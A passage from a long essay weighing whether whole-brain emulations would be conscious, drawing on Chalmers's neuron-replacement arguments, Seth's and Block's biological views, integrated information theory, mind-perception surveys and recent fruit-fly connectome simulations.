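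Searle described a different possibility, in which you realize with horror that you are going blind as the chips replace your neurons. You try to say so, but hear yourself say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the system for this realization to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle presumably doesn't think the chips are having the thought. Only a strong dualist, who thinks beliefs can change without any change in how the brain functions, could accept Searle's story.

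An Econlib reader named Craig objected that if we replaced neurons with lumps of plastic one at a time, no single swap would make a noticeable difference, yet the person would end up dead. The comparison is flawed because plastic does none of a neuron's work, so the person's speech and memory would fail along with his experience, whereas speech and memory stay intact throughout Chalmers's series of replacements. Chalmers says that in ordinary cases of fading experience, such as falling asleep, a person's functioning changes too.

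Hanson's verdict requires more than that ems be conscious, since a conscious em could be miserable doing what its original enjoyed. Chalmers has a further argument against such differences. He imagines that surgeons install a silicon backup for one part of your brain, with a switch to choose between the two circuits. If the silicon made red things look blue, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple in front of you alternate between looking red and looking blue, yet you would notice no change. Chalmers originally thought this argument was stronger than the one about fading qualia, but Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument.

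### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that anyone could carry out the replacement. One of his examples, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He also cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, who found that spiking helps protect some neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a neuron's signals depend partly on its own upkeep. If the chips can't match all this, installing them will change the person's behavior, and we lose the reason to think that the person's experience must stay the same.

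Chalmers anticipated this objection. His principle applies only to duplicates, and if silicon can't do a neuron's job, there is no silicon duplicate. The objection is mainly a reason to doubt that anyone can build ems. An em also avoids part of the problem, because it is entirely software and doesn't need to sense real gas. Its programmers could store a nitric oxide level for each small region of simulated tissue, though this would take more computing power.

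The builders of an emulation might not bother to model nitric oxide. Hanson asks only for behavior "close to" the original's, and an employer would be happy with an em that wrote good code even if its emulation left nitric oxide out. Chalmers's argument doesn't strictly cover such an em. People stay conscious through a good deal of damage to their neurons, so I doubt a small inaccuracy would end all feeling, but it could change what an em feels without making it a worse programmer.

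### Does the argument trust the wrong witness?

Block's more basic objection, which Seth endorses, is that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on what the brain's parts are like, the person's experience changes as chips replace them, and he may not notice. His reports can't show otherwise, because the set-up guarantees that he says what he would have said without the chips. Chalmers concedes that running his switch experiment would be pointless, since we already know the subject will report no change, but he thinks the report would be hard to dispute.

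Anyone who distrusts the all-silicon duplicate when it claims to feel has the same reason to distrust Joe, whose claims come from the same functional organization. Chalmers relies on a general rule that rational, conscious beings can judge their own experiences correctly. But all the evidence for that rule comes from beings with ordinary brains, so applying it to Joe assumes that the chips make no difference.

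The rule also has apparent exceptions, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that, unlike Joe, they have impaired reasoning. As Mogensen reports, Block thinks this begs the question again, because introspection that fails as badly as Joe's could itself count as a malfunction.

Mogensen himself denies that experience must either fade or vanish suddenly. Suppose people replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue, but it never becomes a statue of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, something similar could happen to Joe. It would become unclear whether he has a brain, and therefore whether he has the original vivid experience, but he would never have a dim experience that he mistakes for the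 vivid one.

This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers find unintelligible. It also requires that no part of the brain's activity be conscious except as part of the whole. Otherwise, a surgeon who replaced only the visual neurons would leave Joe blind without his knowing it. Chalmers's argument means that a biological naturalist who denies that ems feel must accept some claims that are hard to believe, but they can do so without contradiction.

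### What living tissue might add

Caplan never says what a biological brain has that a computer lacks. Seth's main candidates are metabolism and self-maintenance. He thinks only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he allows that life need not be carbon-based. A computer's designers separate its software from its hardware, so the same program can run on another machine. Seth sees no such division in a brain, where each neuron keeps itself alive and its signaling is closely tied to that process. He finds it "myopic" to treat these biological processes as mere support for a computation.

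He says his arguments make it less plausible that computation is enough for consciousness, but don't disprove it. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trends, and more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Block makes a different case in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). He distinguishes the roles that states play in a computation from the mechanisms that fill those roles. Gears and transistors, for example, can both do addition. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block suggests that consciousness may need the underlying "subcomputational" mechanisms. Unlike Seth, he doesn't think the material itself matters. In his view, neurons that used different ions could still support consciousness if they worked in a similar way.

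Block's candidate is electrochemical signaling, in which electrical signals within a cell become chemical signals between cells and then electrical ones again. He told Carroll that comb jellies, which have a purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life, were an evolutionary dead end, while animals with electrochemical systems became far more complex. This is thin evidence, because comb jellies are still around, as a listener pointed out, and complexity isn't consciousness. Block calls the idea "just a speculation". When asked whether computation or the mechanisms beneath it should be the guide to which beings are conscious, he gives each 50%.

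If there were an even chance that ems are conscious, Hanson's verdict would still hold in the earlier example, which required only slightly more than a one-in-ten chance.

A more detailed emulation could include some of what Seth and Block describe. If metabolism matters because it affects when neurons fire, programmers can add each cell's energy supply and waste products to its model. But if it matters because the cell could actually die, more detail won't help. When a simulated neuron starves, a number in memory falls and the chip draws the same current as before. The same problem applies to self-maintenance and the movement of ions across a cell's membrane. The program can simulate both, but a technician still maintains the machine and no ions cross a membrane.

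Timing may be the hardest feature to include in an emulation. Seth notes that digital computation depends only on the order of its steps, whereas brain processes take particular amounts of time. An operator could run an em a thousand times faster than a brain, or pause it for a week between two steps, and it would compute the same results. If experience depends on processes that run continuously in physical time, a more detailed emulation still wouldn't have them.

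None of this shows that the missing physical processes matter. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth and Block have found differences between brains and computers, but neither has explained why those differences should determine whether a system is conscious.

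### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory leads to a similar doubt without appealing to life. On this theory, created by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. The program a machine runs matters only through its effect on that physical structure.

Integrated information is roughly the information a system loses from the cut that damages it least, though the official calculation is more complicated. For example, two lamps could be wired so that at every tick of a clock, each takes on the state, on or off, that the other just had. Anyone who knows the present state of the pair can predict the next one exactly. If we cut the wires and replace the missing inputs with coin flips, we can predict nothing, so the cut loses two bits of information, one per lamp. If each lamp instead copies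 its own last state, the pair is just as predictable, but separating the lamps loses no information because they never affected each other.

Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to computer simulation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They took a system of four on-off units that affect one another and designed a basic computer, made of the same kind of units, that reproduces everything the four units do. By the theory's measure, the four units form a single integrated whole, while the much larger computer breaks up into small fragments, each with very little integration. The result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

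An ordinary computer running an em would have the same defect on a huge scale. Its processors work on a small part of the simulated brain at a time, while most of its memory cells hold their values, like the lamps that copy themselves. The machine would have almost no consciousness, even if the em talked and worked exactly as its original did.

Chalmers would disagree about the step from chips to an ordinary computer. Once chips have replaced all the neurons, each chip still affects its neighbors directly, much as neurons do. In an ordinary computer, one processor has to do the work of many chips. In his paper, Chalmers imagines this change with little clerks in place of chips, who gradually take over each other's jobs until a single clerk does everything from written records. He thinks experience survives that too, as long as the records preserve the pattern of cause and effect. Integrated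 information theorists think experience fades as the clerks merge, although the reports never change, so they have to accept that someone like Joe is possible.

The theory also has the strange consequence that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would score higher than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that on this theory we could easily design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. Even if our intuitions about grids are unreliable, a theory that counts a grid as more conscious than a person needs strong support before we accept it over an em's own report that it is conscious. Studies of human brains can't easily provide that support, because the pattern of signals and the physical structure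 occur together in a brain.

### What different hardware would change

Engineers already make "neuromorphic" chips, which resemble nervous systems more than ordinary processors do. Some communicate in spikes, and some use continuous voltages instead of digital numbers. Under integrated information theory, it matters whether each simulated neuron has its own physical part and connections. A chip that used one circuit to simulate hundreds of neurons in turn would bring back the original problem. Godfrey-Smith (2023), a philosopher who thinks biological properties probably matter, also says that an artificial candidate for even a fly's level of consciousness would need different hardware.

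Such hardware might not suit Hanson's economy, which depends on cheap copying. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to configure chips and found that some of the resulting configurations depended on room temperature. The more a mind depends on the quirks of one device, the harder it is to copy it to others. Employers would also have little reason to pay extra for such hardware if an unfeeling em did the same work.

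| View | Em on an ordinary computer | Em on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Feels what the original felt, if the model is fine-grained enough | The same |
| Searle | Running the program is not enough for a mind | Could have a mind if the hardware has the brain's relevant causal powers |
| Seth | Probably feels nothing | More likely to feel, especially if the hardware is also lifelike |
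| Block | About even odds | Better odds if the hardware shares the brain's mechanisms, such as electrochemical signaling |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no consciousness, however accurate the em | Could be as conscious as a brain, if the physical connections match |

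## What surveys and brain simulations have shown so far

People will probably have to decide how to treat ems before anyone settles which theory of consciousness is right. Hanson thinks their decision is fairly predictable, and his main evidence is a 2007 psychology survey.

### What makes people see a mind

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analyzed 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey asked one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, about all 78 pairs of 13 characters. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, the respondent and a "sociable" robot called Kismet. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm.

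The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then looked for factors. A factor is an underlying score that accounts for why several measurements rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, a single score for general ability will predict most of their exam results. A factor "explains" the share of the variance, or variation in scores, that it predicts. In the survey, one factor explained 88% of the variance in the 18 capacities and a second explained 8%. So if you know roughly how much mind people see in a character overall, you can predict fairly well how they rate its memory or its capacity for fear.

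In Overcoming Bias' *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests*, Hanson concludes that people judge minds by the "duck test" that Caplan rejects, adding up many weak surface clues. He argues that we can predict how people will treat a new kind of creature just from the capacities it appears to have and how much they want an excuse to mistreat it. He notes that slave owners often rated slaves low on many capacities at once. An em could plan and complain as well as the person it came from, so he expects most people to think it has feelings too.

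The survey supports this less directly than he suggests. Most respondents answered only one of the 24 questions, so the 88% describes averages across different people. It can't show that anyone uses the same clues to judge both pain and planning.

### Kismet and the bets

Caplan draws the opposite lesson from the same data. In Bet On It's *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, he points out that Kismet scored almost zero on the paper's Experience factor, lower than the dead woman. Every living character made of biochemicals scored at least around the midpoint. He concludes that most people don't think the robot is conscious at all, and he agrees with them.

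The supplement by Gray and colleagues lists how strongly each capacity correlates with each of their two factors, Experience and Agency. Those correlations imply that each factor explains about 48% of the variance after "rotation", a standard step that divides the same variation between the factors in a way that is easier to interpret. Caplan says, as their paper does, that Experience explains 88%, which isn't quite right. Experience correlates most strongly with hunger and fear, and Agency with self-control and morality. The question about consciousness, which asked who was more capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", correlates about equally with both. An em's obvious skill at planning might therefore lead people to call it conscious, even if they doubted that it could feel hungry.

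Caplan is still right to focus on Experience when the issue is how people would treat ems. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and only 0.26 with Agency.

Hanson replies that Kismet is a poor stand-in for an em. The survey described a machine that communicates by gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles", and he thinks people correctly guessed that it was bad at most of the listed capacities. He says that expecting all robots to score as low is like expecting all two-legged creatures to rate low because a Barbie doll does. The choice of capacities may also have counted against the robot. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) note in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* that people sometimes see minds in robots even when they can't attribute plainly biological capacities, such as hunger, to them.

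Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds on an extended survey that included fictional robots, such as those in *Westworld*. He predicted that people would see them as creatures we should avoid hurting. Caplan declined on Econlib (2017), partly because he puts little stock in any one academic paper, and partly because he thinks such answers predict behavior badly. Most people who endorse vegetarianism, he says, don't practice it. He proposed other bets:

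- No country that now has more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job.
- The United States will not extend the 13th Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs.
- If someone repeated the 2007 survey with an em added, the em would score below 0.6 on Experience, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a fetus gets about 0.5. He would stake no more than $500 on this one.

Hanson and Caplan couldn't agree on terms. When a reader suggested that they run a survey, Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that it would be hard to reproduce, and that he and Caplan would find it even harder to agree on a description of an em. The description is a real obstacle, because "a woman who remembers her childhood and now lives in a computer" and "a program that calculates what a dead woman's neurons would have done" could describe the same em, and I expect them to get very different scores. Scores for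 fictional robots are no easier to interpret, because human actors play the robots and the script often makes it clear that they suffer.

### One scale or several?

Later researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had every participant rate every entity on every capacity, which avoids averaging across different people. They used at least 40 entities, including a rock, a whale and Siri. A single dimension fitted best in all four studies and explained 80% to 85% of the variance. This is better support for Hanson than the original survey, though the participants were psychology students in groups of 37 to 156, and the four studies together covered only 11 capacities.

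Surveys that ask about more capacities may reveal more dimensions. Weisman and colleagues, cited by Tzelios and colleagues, asked about 40 capacities and found three dimensions, for bodily states, emotions and thought. The number of dimensions may also depend on culture. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) found the two familiar dimensions among Americans and Canadians but three among Fijians, the third covering social relationships.

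Hanson said he would be wrong if a bigger survey found a large factor associated with being artificial or made of silicon, but none of these studies reports one. A separate dimension for the body would still be a problem for his view, since people might grant an em thoughts and emotions while denying that it could have bodily sensations such as pain.

Even if Hanson is right about all this, the surveys can only predict how people would treat ems, not whether ems feel. The ratings still matter for the welfare verdict, because if ems feel, an owner who thinks of them as software has less reason to treat them well. In *Robin's Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, Caplan predicts that people would treat ems worse than they treat animals and more like videogame characters.

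### What philosophers and other experts think

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, cite the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, with 36% accepting or leaning toward it. This figure doesn't measure how many think ems would feel, because a philosopher who appeals to laws of nature, as Chalmers does, can reject functionalism and still agree with Hanson.

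The same survey also included a question about whether a person survives uploading. The answers don't bear on Hanson's verdict, because someone could answer that the original person dies and still believe that the upload is a new, fully conscious person.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Participants estimated how likely it was that some computer systems of each type, including brain simulations, could in principle have subjective experiences, and which type would come first.

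| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| None will ever exist | – | 20% |

The experts gave an 88% chance that *some* brain simulation could have experiences. Hanson's verdict needed only a 10% chance in the earlier example, but that was the chance that his ems in particular would have them. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a chip for every neuron could answer "almost certainly" to the survey question and still doubt that an em on an ordinary computer would feel anything. The 88% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how likely these experts think it is that Hanson's ems would feel. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that their sample leans toward people who take digital minds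 seriously.

Most participants doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience, so they share the assumption that makes Caplan's objection matter. However, Caviola and Saad suspect that these participants overlooked some of the arguments against that assumption.

### Virtual flies

The most advanced simulations that use a complete wiring map, or connectome, are of fruit flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same settings, and that the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. Despite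 this simplicity, when the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body with 87 joints. In its video, the fly follows a taste trail toward food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that much of this comes from outside the brain model. Real flies have over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses the simulated activity of a handful of them to steer controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. The visual system is "decorative", meaning it hardly affects what the fly does. The model mostly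 leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The company gives no measure of how closely its fly's behavior matches a real one's.

Eon nevertheless announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, had told it not to say so without very good evidence. Hanson, also an adviser, reposted Hayworth's complaint.

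*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) describes a deliberately absurd experiment that shows why the video is weak evidence. Tuthill and his colleagues connected the wiring map of a nematode worm to the body of a virtual fly, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the walking clearly came from the trained network.

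*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Hanson's definition of an em mentions only outputs, but his method of copying every cell is meant to produce an emulation in this stricter sense.

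Some newer fly models come closer to that standard because researchers have checked what happens inside them. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs, and activated the command neurons that reach it from the brain. The command neuron that best produced a rhythm in the leg neurons was already known to biologists as one for walking. By removing neurons from the model, they found that a circuit of three was enough to generate the rhythm.

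In November 2026, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented a virtual fly model that links each of the 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of its command neurons produced activity similar to that seen in a living fly making the same turn (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward also made it turn.

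### From a fly to a person

Computers are the furthest along of Hanson's three technologies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations, run on large computing clusters, that approach the human brain in size but use simplified neurons and don't reproduce a real person's wiring.

Scanning is much further behind. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. But costs have fallen quickly, partly thanks to AI, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

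Cell models may be the hardest part. A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, and researchers can't yet reliably tell what a cell does from its structure. They could instead fit the models to recordings of brain activity, but nobody has recorded even 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, usually too slowly to detect individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

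We can't learn much from today's models about whether an em would feel. Mineault flatly denies that virtual fly brains are conscious, after one Reddit user worried that people were torturing them. But even if he is wrong about the flies, we could infer little from them about a copy of a human brain with working memory and moods.

### What could a better simulation show?

A perfect match in behavior wouldn't settle the dispute, since Hanson and a biological naturalist can both expect a good em to behave like its original. After the digital sphinx, even a functionalist should want to examine an em's internal activity. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, argues that a proper test of the fly model would check whether its neurons reproduce known biological patterns of activity. If an em passed that test too, most functionalists would be satisfied, but a biological naturalist could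 still doubt that it was conscious, because the test compares only patterns of signals.

Experiments could still weaken some of the positions. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that only experiments can decide. Candidates include glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), hormones and the way signaling molecules spread. If a model without metabolism reproduced everything an animal's neurons do, Seth's doubt that a chip could replace a neuron would be much weaker. He could still hold that metabolism is necessary for feeling, but if leaving it out changes none of the brain's signals, it is hard to see how metabolism could explain why people say they feel anything.

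If simple models kept failing until their builders added such details, ems would be more expensive and probably further off, but that wouldn't show that ems feel nothing. The success of the simple fly model only mildly suggests that much of the detail can be left out. Mineault notes that wiring largely drives a fly's brain, while learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex.

Caplan's dualism is easier to test, because it implies that a model made only of cells should make some wrong predictions. Data for a first attempt are starting to appear. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and wiring of the same zebrafish's brain. A fish may be too simple to challenge Caplan's view, but he uses a mouse as an example of something conscious. If a model of a mouse's brain predicted its activity as accurately as anyone could measure, leaving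 nothing for a mind to do, he would have to say that mouse minds do nothing or that human minds work differently. A failed model would be much weaker evidence for his view, because for a long time the most likely explanation would be that its builders had left something out.
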